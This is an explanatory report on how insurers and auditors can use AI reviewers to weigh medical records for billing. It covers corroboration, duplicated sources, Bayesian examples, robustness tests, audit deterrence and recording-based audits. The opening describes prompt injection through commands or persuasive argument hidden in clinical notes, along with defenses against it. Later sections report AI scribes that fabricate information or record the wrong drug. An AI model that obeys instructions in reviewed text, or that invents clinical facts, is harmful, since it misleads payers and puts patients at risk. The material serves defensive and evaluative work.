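A practice that wants payment has a financial interest in how its record is read. The record may be entirely true, but the reviewer should treat it as evidence and never follow instructions in it. Language models don't reliably keep the two apart. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre: the operator's instructions and the text under review reach the model as one sequence, with no firm boundary between them. David C doubts that this will ever be fully fixed, and recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do. An insurer could restrict the model that reads Ruth's notes to filling in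 a form with fixed fields. A command hidden in a note might then corrupt the form, but it couldn't release a payment or change the criteria.

Text that argues for a conclusion is harder to guard against than text that gives a command, because clinicians argue for conclusions in every note. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) propose a defense based on how doctors organize their notes. One model separates the patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from clinical judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. Another checks each judgment against the findings alone, so a judgment can't serve as evidence for itself. The system then decides again without the judgments that failed the check.

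This defense cut the success rate of misleading text by more than 80% on medical exam questions and barely changed accuracy on clean cases. It cut the rate of harmful answers by only about half when the task was to write free-text recommendations. It also relies on the findings being accurate. In a disputed claim, the practice wrote those too, so the reviewer still has to check them.

Extracting the claims first turns a persuasive narrative into a list that the reviewer can check. Suppose Ruth's insurer has asked for her file because it doubts the diagnosis of vascular disease. The list might look like this:

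| Claim | Where it appears | First source | Outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | Most notes for years | A blood test | Later blood tests, dispensed drugs |
| Vascular disease with complications | Twelve notes by three authors | One old hospital letter | None found |
| Numb feet at night | Latest note | Ruth, during the visit | None likely |
| New drug for nerve pain | Latest note | The doctor's plan | A pharmacy record, if Ruth collected it |

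The list shows that years of test results support the diabetes diagnosis, while a single letter supports the vascular disease. The original prose made the two look about equally well established.

Current models seem able to extract claims from text. In a check reported in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 answers they came from. They found one factual error and three missing claims. Another 13 claims were correct but made no sense without the surrounding text. The answers were tidy passages of biography, science and geography, so a hospital chart would probably produce more of these mistakes.

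In a chart, the missing context is often a date or a degree of doubt. "Stopped dobutamine" may be true on Monday and false on Wednesday, and "recurrence unlikely" must not become "recurrence considered". Each entry should therefore keep the original words, their date and any hedge. As a further precaution, *VERGE* (2026), a system that extracts symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer from clinical notes, withholds the note from the component that puts claims into a standard format, so that component can't add evidence of its own.

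### Counting sources instead of mentions

The vascular disease appears in twelve notes, and a model may take that as agreement among doctors. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested this with news reports about invented people. Given one report of a false claim, two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, accepted it 6% and 21% of the time. Given three identical copies from different outlets, they accepted it 71% and 90% of the time. The acceptance rate for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 64% to 76%, which could be due to chance.

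Telling the models about the copying helped only some of them. When told that all three reports came from one source, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, but the answers from Llama 3.2 and phi4 hardly changed. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that instructions about credibility and repetition weakened the bias toward repeated claims but did not remove it in most models. Newer models may do better, but it is safer for the insurer's software to merge the copies before the model reads the file.

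Metales and colleagues inserted claims into about 15,000 real articles and tested showing models only one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from around 60% to 9%, and the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

Copies that an AI has reworded are harder to find. The researchers' text-matching program caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that three language models had rewritten. A test that checked whether the later report named any new people, places or organizations worked much better on the rewritten articles. A medical version could look for new dates, measurements or drugs. If a later note about Ruth's vascular disease adds none of these, it probably repeats the letter. But the news test caught only 17% of the reports that journalists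 had written from a shared source, so a reviewer would still miss many retellings.

Merging too many notes is also a mistake. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) changed only how the same text was divided into records. Splitting one source into four records increased its influence on the model by 10 to 33 percentage points, and merging four separate sources into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points. If a surgeon had examined Ruth's legs independently and reached the same diagnosis, software that grouped notes by topic would merge the two notes and erase a real second opinion. The reviewer should group notes by where the information came from.

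To weigh a single record, an AI reviewer needs to trace each claim back through the record system's logs. The text is a poor guide to where a claim came from, because models give more weight to a claimed source even when nothing authenticates it, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026). The same paper warns that separate messages that share an upstream tool may contain much less independent information than their number suggests. If one AI drafted a visit note, a discharge summary and an authorization letter from one chart, the reviewer should count them as a single source for any fact they share.

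Medicare is about to apply a simple version of this step. Under CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), a diagnosis that a plan found by reviewing charts will no longer count toward risk scores unless the plan can link it to a specific visit. Members who switch insurers are exempt. CMS expects the change to lower payments by an average of 1.53%. The rule would exclude Ruth's vascular disease if her plan had taken it directly from the old letter. It wouldn't exclude the diagnosis if an AI scribe had copied it into the draft for her latest visit, because it would then be linked to a visit.

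### How cheaply an author could alter each kind of evidence

Corroboration is worth more when it would have been hard for the note's author to produce. Nobody seems to have measured this difficulty for medical records, so the ranking here, from easiest to alter to hardest, is a judgment based on who controls each entry.

| Evidence | What it takes to alter | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
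| Free text | Typing a sentence, or leaving one in a draft | Whether the event happened |
| Problem list | A click, after which the entry may stay for years | Whether the condition is current |
| Order | A click, but other staff may act on it | Whether the patient has the condition |
| Laboratory value | Tampering with the sample or the laboratory's system | Why the doctor tested, and how often |
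| Dispensed drug | A prescription, a pharmacy and a patient who collects it | Which condition the drug was for |
| Recording | Editing the audio or staging the conversation | Anything nobody said aloud |

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) shows how unreliable free text, the easiest kind of evidence to produce, can be. Observers followed nine emergency doctors in training through 180 visits between 2016 and 2018, when billing still rewarded long histories and examinations. The doctors thought the study was about how they used their time. Observers and audio recordings confirmed only 38.5% of the body systems the doctors documented asking about, and 53.2% of those they documented examining.

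The errors were much less common in examinations related to the patient's main complaint, where they would have mattered most. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, the researchers couldn't confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 ear, nose and throat examinations. A reviewer should therefore give a finding about the main complaint more credit than a routine normal finding elsewhere in the same note.

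Federal auditors already look for corroboration outside the note. A patient with an acute stroke nearly always goes to a hospital, so the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) looked for stroke codes on doctors' claims with no matching hospital diagnosis in the same year. Its report *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million* states that the medical records supported none of the 97 sampled codes.

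The auditors check drug records in a similar way. In guidance for doctors, the insurer GuideWell quotes a federal test that flags a single diagnosis of embolism, a blockage usually caused by a clot, if no pharmacy dispensed an anticoagulant during the year. The test covers vascular disease with complications, the payment category in Ruth's file. If her old letter accurately describes a clot that doctors treated years ago, the current code is probably wrong, and the right entry is a history of embolism, which adds nothing to her risk score.

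### One diagnosis and two kinds of corroboration

Take the hospital whose coding assistant left it with recorded diagnoses that were right 45% of the time. Suppose a certain laboratory finding is present in 90% of the true cases and 10% of the false ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a particular diagnosis is right once the reviewer has looked for the finding:

Present: (0.45 × 0.90) ÷ (0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.10) = 0.405 ÷ 0.460 = 88%

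Absent: (0.45 × 0.10) ÷ (0.45 × 0.10 + 0.55 × 0.90) = 0.045 ÷ 0.540 = 8%

Now suppose doctors give a transfusion in 10% of true cases and 0.5% of false ones. A transfusion raises the chance that the diagnosis is right to 94%. But most patients with the condition don't need one, so its absence is almost uninformative:

No transfusion: (0.45 × 0.90) ÷ (0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.995) = 0.405 ÷ 0.952 = 43%

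The difference is clearer if an insurer turns each sign into a rule and applies it to 1,000 recorded diagnoses.

| Rule | Correct diagnoses accepted | Correct diagnoses rejected | False diagnoses accepted | False diagnoses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require the laboratory finding | 405 | 45 | 55 | 495 |
| Require a transfusion | 45 | 405 | 3 | 547 |

The transfusion rule stops nearly all of the false diagnoses, but it also rejects nine out of ten correct ones. Those rejections cost the hospital money, and patients could be denied treatment if a later authorization depends on the diagnosis. Under the laboratory rule, the insurer pays for 55 false diagnoses, and those patients' charts still list an illness they don't have, which a later doctor may treat.

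Transfusions are still useful for comparing hospitals. Before this hospital bought its assistant, 76% of its recorded diagnoses were right, so about 77 in every 1,000 came with a transfusion. Afterwards, the number fell to 48. Over 1,000 records, a drop that large is unlikely to be chance, and an insurer would have good reason to investigate. So a sign can help an insurer spot a suspicious hospital even if it is useless for judging one of its patients. The Blue Cross analyses used transfusions to compare hospitals, and the hospitals objected mostly to using them to judge individual patients.

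The result also depends on the starting figure. At a hospital where 76% of recorded diagnoses are right, a missing laboratory finding leaves a 26% chance that the diagnosis is correct, compared with 8% here. An insurer can't take its starting figure from federal audits, because the auditors pick codes that already look wrong. According to WilmerHale (2025), a law firm, one such audit of Humana found 218 of 240 codes unsupported. Applying that failure rate to ordinary records would lead a reviewer to reject many correct diagnoses.

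### Tests and treatments ordered for the code

A hospital that knows which finding the reviewer wants can look for it more often. Suppose it runs the laboratory test three times and reports the diagnosis if any result is positive. If the results are independent, the share of false cases with at least one positive result rises from 10% to 27%:

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

After a positive result, the diagnosis is then 75% likely to be right instead of 88%, even though nobody has altered any values. Repeated tests on one patient aren't independent, so the true effect would usually be smaller. The reviewer should still look at every result, including the normal ones, and check whether the practice tests similar patients more often than other practices do.

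Treatments can support a code in the same way. If an insurer accepted an embolism code only when an anticoagulant had been dispensed, a doctor could satisfy the rule by prescribing one, and a patient who didn't need the drug would risk serious bleeding. Using a missing treatment as a reason to review the record is therefore safer than making treatment a condition of payment.

The timing of an order can show whether a coding question might have prompted it. Nadia's doctor prescribed iron tablets before the coding assistant asked about anemia, so the question can't have prompted the prescription. An order placed ten minutes after the question would be weaker evidence of anemia. The prescription also isn't fully independent of the blood test that led to it. If the doctor prescribed iron only because the hemoglobin result was low, the prescription adds little to that result.

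### Criteria, missing information and conflicts

After sorting the evidence, the reviewer can compare it with the written rules. Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, tested one way to do this on 36 synthetic cases modeled on Germany's fee schedule. Ordinary software checks whether each code exists, exceeds its maximum quantity or excludes another code. The model classifies only whether the documentation supports an item, contradicts it or lacks required information. A verdict of support or contradiction must include a word-for-word quotation from the record, and the software discards the verdict if the quotation isn't in the record.

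A list of what each service required helped all four models recognize missing information. Out of 14 such items, one model went from 7 correct to 13 and another from 0 to 5. But the full method didn't consistently beat a single request that contained everything. With the full method, one medical model's wrongful approvals fell from 14 to 5, but another model's correct outcomes fell from 35 to 28, though it wrongly approved no cases under either method. So the main advantage is that people can see why the system reached its decision. A matching quotation proves only that the words are in the record, so this step comes after corroboration.

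Separate answers for each criterion are especially useful when a policy is long. In *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that includes insurers' authorization reviews, cases involve 9.2 clinical criteria on average and as many as 50. A practice that learns which criterion failed can send the missing fact instead of guessing why the request was refused.

Some cases should then go to a person. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) describes an audit that removes findings nobody can trace to the page and sends ambiguous ones to people when the stakes are high. In a medical claim, the evidence might conflict because a diagnosis meets every written criterion but contradicts a laboratory result, or because two doctors who examined the patient separately disagreed. The person should receive the list of claims with their sources, since the model's summary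 could repeat the mistake that caused the conflict.

Human review is expensive, so its use has to depend on how much money is at stake. In the laboratory example, 540 of the 1,000 diagnoses lack the finding, and 45 of those are correct. If a person reviewed all 540 without making mistakes, it would take an average of 12 reviews to find each correct diagnosis. At a hypothetical $50 per review, that would cost $600, which is reasonable for a diagnosis worth $1,000 but not for a $40 difference in visit level. For small amounts, an insurer would do better to pay the claim and check a sample later.

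### Whether to discount AI-written text

There is a reasonable case for trusting AI-drafted text less. It takes almost no effort to produce, it sometimes describes examinations that never happened, and a signature doesn't show how carefully the doctor read it. If a record system labels such text, a reviewer could easily give it less weight.

But knowing who wrote a note is a poor substitute for checking its content. In the experiment on padded hospital charts, Liu and colleagues found that AI rewording did almost no harm when the facts stayed the same. Human text has its own problems. In the emergency department study, Berdahl and colleagues confirmed 36.7% of the documented symptom questions when a human scribe helped and 40.1% when none did. For examinations, the figures were 53.6% and 52.8%. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference, but using a scribe clearly wasn't the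 main problem.

Giving less weight to notes labeled as AI-drafted would also discourage disclosure. Dai and colleagues suggest that policymakers and large health systems require transparency about AI-drafted content. If the label lowered a practice's chance of payment, the practice would have a reason to remove it or have staff retype the draft. The policy would then mainly hurt practices that disclosed their use of AI, and their patients.

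It makes more sense to use the label to decide what to check. If Ruth described her numbness on the recording, the sentence reporting it deserves the same credit whoever typed it. If reduced sensation in her feet first appeared in the AI draft and nobody mentioned it on the recording, the reviewer should ask the doctor whether the examination took place. A finding the doctor typed in afterwards doesn't raise that doubt, though it is still free text.

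### Whether to publish the criteria

When an insurer publishes its criteria, honest practices learn what they need to document, but dishonest ones also learn what to invent. If the insurer covers an expensive drug only when the note describes two failed treatments, an AI can add both in seconds. Keeping the rule secret makes this harder, at least for a while.

Keeping its criteria secret would protect the insurer less against large health systems, which can work out what gets approved from thousands of decisions and adjust their software. Small clinics can't do this, so their patients would face refusals over details that their doctors could easily have supplied. Dai and colleagues want regulators to make downcoding criteria transparent and open to appeal, and they worry that clinics with fewer resources will fall further behind.

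Frankel and Kartik's model also gives a reason to publish how an AI reviewer weighs notes. In the model, a reader gains by committing to give manipulable text less weight because writers respond by inflating less, which they can do only if they know about the commitment.

HHS OIG's *Toolkit* includes the federal auditors' database queries for finding high-risk diagnosis codes. Earlier audits had found about 70% of these codes unsupported. Insurers had asked how the auditors chose the codes, and the inspector general hoped the insurers would correct their own errors. It isn't clear whether they have. The stroke audit covers payments for 2021, two years before the toolkit appeared, so it can't show any effect.

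The harm from publishing the criteria depends on what evidence they require. Pharmacy records of two earlier drugs are much harder to fake than a sentence about them. But strictly requiring those records can hurt patients who took a drug years ago under another insurer, and others may have to take a drug their doctor expects to fail. The case for publishing is stronger as long as the criteria rely on evidence near the bottom of the ranking table and allow a doctor to explain why it is missing. The insurer can still keep secret which records it will check.

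### Whether silence should count against the patient

Payers have a good argument for treating an undocumented fact as unproven. They can't pay for everything that might have happened, and practices would have little reason to keep complete records if gaps had no consequences. The absence of a diagnosis from a chart can also be evidence against it, because a hospital whose software searches every chart for that diagnosis will rarely miss it.

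How much a gap in a record proves depends on what is missing. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a 2009 review, compares medical records with observed or recorded visits. In one of the studies it covers, records captured 83% of blood pressure measurements but only 31% of the occasions when doctors advised patients about smoking. Records rarely listed either service when it hadn't been provided. If half of all patients receive each service and a note mentions neither, there is still a 15% chance that the doctor measured the patient's blood pressure and a 41% chance that the doctor gave advice on smoking. A missing blood pressure reading is therefore fairly strong evidence that the doctor didn't take one, but a missing mention of smoking advice is almost no evidence that the doctor didn't give any.

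How much weight a note deserves also depends on who wrote it. In *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) compared 135 recorded surgical ward rounds with the notes junior doctors made of them. The notes left out 28.3% of the important points and got another 4.1% wrong. The most accurate junior doctor recorded 88.9% of the important points correctly and the least accurate 35.5%.

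Suppose an insurer requires three facts before it approves a scan, and both of those doctors have patients who qualify. If the first doctor records each fact 88.9% of the time and the second 35.5%, independently of the other facts, all three will appear in the notes for 70% of the first doctor's patients (0.889³) and about 4% of the second's (0.355³). The patients are equally ill, and none of them control what the doctor writes. A reviewer that treats a missing fact as an unmet requirement would refuse the scan to nearly all of the second doctor's qualifying patients.

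Auditors may call a diagnosis "unsupported" because of a problem with the record. *OIG audit finds unsupported stroke diagnoses may have led to millions*, from ACDIS, an association of documentation specialists, reports that auditors counted 4 of the 97 stroke records as unsupported because nobody could find them. Others failed because the record was illegible or a pharmacist had signed it. Those may be sound reasons to recover a payment, but they don't show that the patient didn't have the condition.

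The reviewer should therefore distinguish "the record contradicts this" from "the record doesn't show this", as Hölter and colleagues do. It should search again before reporting that something is absent. *VERGE* sends back a "no" from its first reader if a second check of the note finds good evidence for the symptom.

The reviewer's next step should depend on who would be harmed by a mistake. If the care has already taken place, the practice can reasonably bear the cost of a missing fact once it has had a chance to supply that fact. If the request comes before treatment, a mistake harms a patient who may be waiting in pain. The reviewer should then ask the doctor for the specific fact, and pass an urgent request to a person if the answer doesn't arrive in time.

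## Testing the reviewer and auditing the authors

An insurer that writes the seven steps into its AI reviewer's instructions still has to check whether the model follows them. The model's explanations are little help, because AI judges almost never mention the source labels that sway them. A more reliable test is to change a record in a known way and see what happens to the decision. The insurer also has to find out whether practices' records are becoming less accurate, and give practices a reason to keep them accurate.

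### Five tests of an AI reviewer

| What the tester does | Correct result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Submits the identical file twice | Same decision | The decision is partly chance |
| Rewords the file but keeps every fact | Same decision | Payment depends on writing style |
| Changes one decisive fact | The decision changes | The reviewer isn't using the evidence |
| Adds copied text, boilerplate or an AI summary | Same decision, no new diagnoses | Note inflation pays |
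| Has several scribes draft notes from one visit | Same payment wherever the facts match | Payment depends on the software |

Nobody seems to have published results of all five tests for an insurer's reviewer. The closest template comes from consumer finance. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) told AI models to rewrite 1,000 complaints about American financial companies in 36 styles and keep every fact. The styles suggested writers of different ages, places, education and income. Three AI systems then decided whether each writer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

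Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. The changes mostly cancelled out, so average rates for different groups of writers differed by at most half a percentage point. An insurer that tracked only its overall approval rate would miss this instability.

Practices could exploit it even if it favored no particular style. Suppose a refused request has a 5% chance of approval each time the practice rewords it. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one approval is 40%:

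1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Real attempts aren't independent, since decisions on borderline cases change more easily than decisions on clear ones. But a practice that pays $5 for a letter has little reason to send only one. The insurer could prevent repeated attempts by letting its first decision stand unless the new letter contains a new fact.

A reviewer that approved everything would pass the rewording test, so the insurer also has to test it with changed facts. Priest's fact edits added a documented bank error, turned the problem into the customer's own mistake, or multiplied every dollar amount by ten. All three systems responded 49 to 387 times as strongly to these edits as to changes in style. Medical claims may be harder, since models in *InsClaimBench* often failed to reverse a decision after a relevant fact changed.

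The best edits have a consequence that the tester knows in advance. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives the example of heparin, a drug that prevents clots. If the patient weighs 100 kilograms instead of 50, the calculated dose doubles from 1,500 units to 3,000. In Ruth's case, the tester could change "worse, new drug started" to "stable, no change in treatment", and the visit should then drop from level 4 to level 3.

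The tester has to change every copy of the fact, which is harder than it sounds. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their study of three scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to delete single facts from clinical notes. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 44% of the attempts to remove every trace failed a later check.

Deleting a whole category of evidence can show what the reviewer relied on. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) did this with categories such as skin symptoms and rescored the diagnosis each time. An insurer could remove the AI-written summary from Nadia's file and leave her hemoglobin results in place. If the reviewer then rejected her anemia diagnosis, it had been relying on the summary's wording. A clinician still has to interpret the result, because some evidence should affect the diagnosis,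 as skin findings do for lupus.

### When a rewording changes the meaning

Automatic measures of similarity can rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as close matches. To avoid this, *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) required at least two of three language models to judge that the original and reworded versions of each medical question implied each other. Of 2,000 reworded questions, 1,776 passed, and 1,761 of those also passed further checks by AI judges and a clinician.

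They also measured how often at least one rewording changed whether the model's answer was correct. That worst case matters more to an insurer than the average, because a practice needs only one wording that works.

AI reviewers can also be compared with physicians. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, asked ten physicians and five language models whether patients could manage at home, needed a visit or needed a test. GPT-4o was initially slightly more accurate than the physicians (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell 10 points when the patient's description became more emotional or colloquial.

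The researchers then kept only cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after a change of tone or gender. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average and Qwen2.5 lost 13.0, while the physicians' accuracy changed by less than one point. These are older models, so the numbers may not apply to current ones. The method would suit an insurer that already employs nurses and doctors to review claims. But it can miss subtle changes, because two versions can lead to the same yes-or-no answer without being clinically equivalent. For payment, "perhaps a bit worse" and "progressively worsening" should count as different facts.

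One possible fix is to rewrite every record in a single plain style before the reviewer sees it. When Priest tried this with complaints, it removed about nine-tenths of the education and income gaps in one system but reversed two gaps in another. It didn't make individual decisions more stable.

### Padding and competing scribes

The padding test should count how many unsupported diagnoses the reviewer accepts, because Liu and colleagues found that average quality scores barely reflected them. The test should also include ordinary mistakes. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work that tested automated diagnosis coding on notes with simulated typos and missing acronyms.

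Ontario has carried out the first half of the test on competing scribes. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) reports that the province's procurement agency gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings and that medical professionals judged the notes. Of the 20 scribes the agency approved, 9 fabricated information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

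These vendors passed because note accuracy made up only 4% of the score and had no minimum. They also produced the notes offline, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result. The agency has agreed to set minimum thresholds and to consider live demonstrations.

The second half would be to give all 20 notes to an AI reviewer and compare the payments. If two notes contain the same facts but earn different amounts, the reviewer is at fault. The scribe is at fault when a note lists a drug that nobody prescribed, though a reviewer with only the note may have no way to tell.

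Small tests can be falsely reassuring. If a reviewer's decision never changes in 100 reworded records, the true rate of change could still be about 3%. With no changes in 1,000 records, the rate is probably below 0.3%.

### Watching for drift

An insurer or hospital also needs to know when coding is moving away from patients' actual condition. Such a shift is easier to see when it follows a software update than when human habits change slowly. Aslim and colleagues report that Abridge's models don't learn automatically from doctors' edits. The company compares each new model with the old one in blinded tests, then releases it to a small group of trained early adopters. Doctors still on the old version are a natural comparison group, but early adopters who volunteer may differ from other doctors, so it would be fairest to choose the early group at random.

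Suppose some hospitals install an update to their coding assistant and others wait. All of these numbers are invented.

| Per 1,000 births | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Updated hospitals, anemia codes | 80 | 120 |
| Updated hospitals, women with hemoglobin low enough for anemia | 100 | 101 |
| Updated hospitals, women treated for anemia | 60 | 61 |
| Other hospitals, anemia codes | 80 | 86 |

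The update is associated with 34 extra codes per 1,000 births:

(120 − 80) − (86 − 80) = 34

Laboratory results and treatment hardly changed, so sicker patients don't explain the increase in codes. Some of the new codes may correct old omissions, because the hospitals used to code only 80 cases when 100 women had low hemoglobin. But there are now 120 codes and only 101 low results, so at least 19 codes belong to women without a low result. Insurance claims don't include laboratory values or the software version, so hospitals would have to report both.

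Monitoring on this scale produces many false alarms. An insurer that tracks 10 diagnoses at 200 hospitals makes 2,000 comparisons a month. If it investigates every result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, it will have about 100 alarms a month even if nothing has changed. If it investigates only when the same signal appears again in the next month's patients, about five will remain.

UCSF has built a platform called IMPACC to monitor clinical AI over long periods. Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring there, describes a visit that ended in a decision to stop tacrolimus, an immune-suppressing drug, because of serious side effects. The scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." Comparing notes with pharmacy records could reveal such errors across thousands of patients. The platform tracks how AI affects clinicians, patients and workflow, but its published framework doesn't include payment.

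### Why a reviewer trained on past decisions gets worse

A model trained on old claims learns which wording used to go with valid bills. Suppose 30% of patients like Ruth are getting worse, and doctors used to write "progressively worsening" for 60% of those patients and 5% of the others. When the phrase appeared, it was right 84% of the time. If a new scribe uses it for 90% of the patients who are getting worse and 50% of those who aren't, it is right only 44% of the time. A reviewer trained on the older notes will overestimate how reliable the phrase is.

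Retraining the reviewer on its recent decisions can make this worse. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false and the reviewer rejects 60 of them, the other 40 go into the next round of training as examples of valid claims unless an audit catches them. Those 40 are also the false claims whose wording was best at getting past the reviewer.

To avoid this, the insurer needs correct answers that don't come from its own model. Every quarter, it could draw a random sample of all claims, both approved and rejected, and have people judge them against laboratory, pharmacy and other outside evidence. Part of each sample should stay out of training. If a reviewer still scores 90% on last year's sample but only 75% on this quarter's, the records have probably changed. But just refitting the weights to the latest notes would return the reviewer to Frankel and Kartik's fixed point.

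### How many audits it takes to deter a false code

Suppose a false code gains a hospital *g*. If an auditor catches it, the hospital repays *g* and also pays a penalty *F*. With a chance *p* of being caught, the hospital's average gain from the false code is:

(1 − p) × g − p × F

This becomes negative, and cheating stops paying, when p is greater than g ÷ (g + F). For a code worth $3,000 and a penalty of $27,000, the threshold is 10%:

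3,000 ÷ (3,000 + 27,000) = 10%

If the hospital only has to repay the money, F is zero and the threshold is 100%. At any lower rate, the hospital sometimes keeps the money and otherwise has what it would have had without the false code.

An honest mistake usually leads only to repayment. The False Claims Act imposes triple damages and a minimum penalty of about $14,300 per claim, which would make F about $20,300 for this code and lower the threshold to about 13%, but it applies only to people who act knowingly. If a coding assistant's default settings add false diagnoses and nobody at the hospital notices, the hospital only has to repay the money. Dai and colleagues suggest that health systems put clawback terms in their vendor contracts that apply when payers offset the extra revenue. This would give vendors a reason to choose cautious settings, though no published study seems to have tested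 such contracts.

Audits also miss some false codes. If a reviewer recognizes 60% of the false codes examined, the insurer has to audit 16.7% of codes to catch 10% of the false ones (10% ÷ 0.6). If the reviewer recognizes fewer than 10%, the insurer can't catch 10% of the false codes even by auditing every code.

A reviewer that wrongly rejects correct codes can cause honest coders to be penalized. If 900 of 1,000 codes are correct and the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the correct codes it examines, examining all 1,000 would produce 45 wrongful rejections. The insurer can reduce these errors by requiring an independent second reviewer to agree before imposing a penalty.

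| Per 1,000 codes | One reviewer | Two reviewers must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Codes audited | 167 | 278 |
| False codes penalized | 10 | 10 |
| Correct codes penalized | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| Total reviews | 167 | 307 |

With one reviewer, 43% of the penalties fall on correct codes. An honest hospital loses an average of $250 for every correct code it submits, compared with about $21 when two reviewers must agree. Requiring agreement takes 140 more reviews and deters false codes equally well. Its advantage would be smaller in practice, because two people who read the same misleading note tend to make the same mistake.

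Penalties also have to be proportional to the gain from upcoding. Under the one-reviewer system, a fixed $27,000 penalty would cost an honest doctor an average of $225 for each correct level 4 visit, which pays only about $40 more than a level 3 visit. The doctor would earn more by billing every visit at level 3. A penalty of nine times the gain, or about $364, avoids this problem and keeps the threshold at 10%.

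These calculations assume that hospitals know the audit rate and care only about money. Many doctors wouldn't submit a false code at any audit rate, so the thresholds are most relevant to managers and vendors who choose software settings for thousands of patients.

### Checking notes against recordings

Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare audio with signed notes. A recording of Ruth's visit could show whether she called her numbness "perhaps a bit worse", whether the doctor prescribed a drug or only mentioned one, and how long they talked. It couldn't show whether the doctor silently tested her feet, or whether the nerve damage had progressed.

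Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, set out rules for auditing transcripts to improve care. An independent body would choose visits at random, with more from high-risk care, and doctors could contest the findings. Auditors could answer "indeterminate" instead of treating everything not said aloud as a failure. A payer could adopt most of this. The auditor could listen to the recording and tell the payer only whether the recording supported the claim, contradicted it or left the question open.

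Misrai and colleagues warn that doctors may start saying things for the auditor's benefit. Ruth's doctor might announce "reduced sensation in both feet" for the same reason that doctors once typed long examinations. Speech would still be harder to fake than text, since Ruth would hear it. Misrai and colleagues also want to keep audits for learning separate from discipline, but a payment audit with penalties would combine the two. Their evidence so far is a small pilot of clinical audit, and no insurer seems to have reported trying recordings in payment audits.

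Any large program would probably use AI to compare notes with transcripts, and the AI would catch additions more reliably than omissions. Fox and colleagues gave eight AI judge designs a transcript with pairs of notes, one correct and one with a single error. The judges picked out the flawed note 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered information, but only 50% to 63% when something was missing (chance is 50%). They would tend to catch an invented examination but miss the omission of a half-hour discussion that justified a higher bill. The judges did better on omissions when they had to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. The better of two versions of this method found 37% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of complete ones.

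The auditor should count only discrepancies that change the payment, because a penalty for any mismatch would apply to nearly every clinician. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from public collections and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every one.

### Consent and deleted recordings

Patients mostly haven't agreed to such audits. The sample chart entry in CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026), written for California physicians, records consent to audio "for documentation purposes". NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* suggests telling patients that the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes, so keeping it for a payer would break that promise.

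Eleven American states require everyone in a conversation to consent before anyone records it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI lawsuit highlights importance of patient consent*. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* notes that recordings can also include details about relatives and friends who never had the chance to agree. A patient who thinks an insurer might listen may say less about alcohol or depression. An audit program would need its own consent, and patients who refuse should get the same care and coverage. But if the patients who agree differ from those who refuse, the audited visits won't represent all the practice's claims.

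Most recordings are also deleted too soon. The network that uses Abridge keeps them for 30 days, and many institutions keep them for less time. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog summary of an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, says that most American institutions delete transcripts once the note is final, mainly for fear of malpractice suits. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* explains that a transcript can become evidence against the doctor if it differs from the signed note. Deletion also protects patients' privacy, so an insurer can't treat it as a sign of guilt.

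A practice could keep a small random sample of recordings until the insurer settles the claims, instead of keeping all of them. The Abridge network's 1,868 physicians average 29 AI-drafted notes a month, or about 54,000 in total. A 2% sample would be about 1,080 recordings a month, enough to estimate a 5% rate of unsupported bills to within about 1.3 percentage points. The sample should be drawn after the doctor signs the notes, so that nobody knows beforehand which ones an auditor might check.

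### Provenance labels

A provenance label would record which software version drafted a sentence, what source it used and whether the doctor changed it. Such labels last longer than recordings and reveal much less about the patient. They could show that Ruth's vascular disease came from an old letter, or that a rise in anemia codes began with one software update, but they can't show whether a statement is true.

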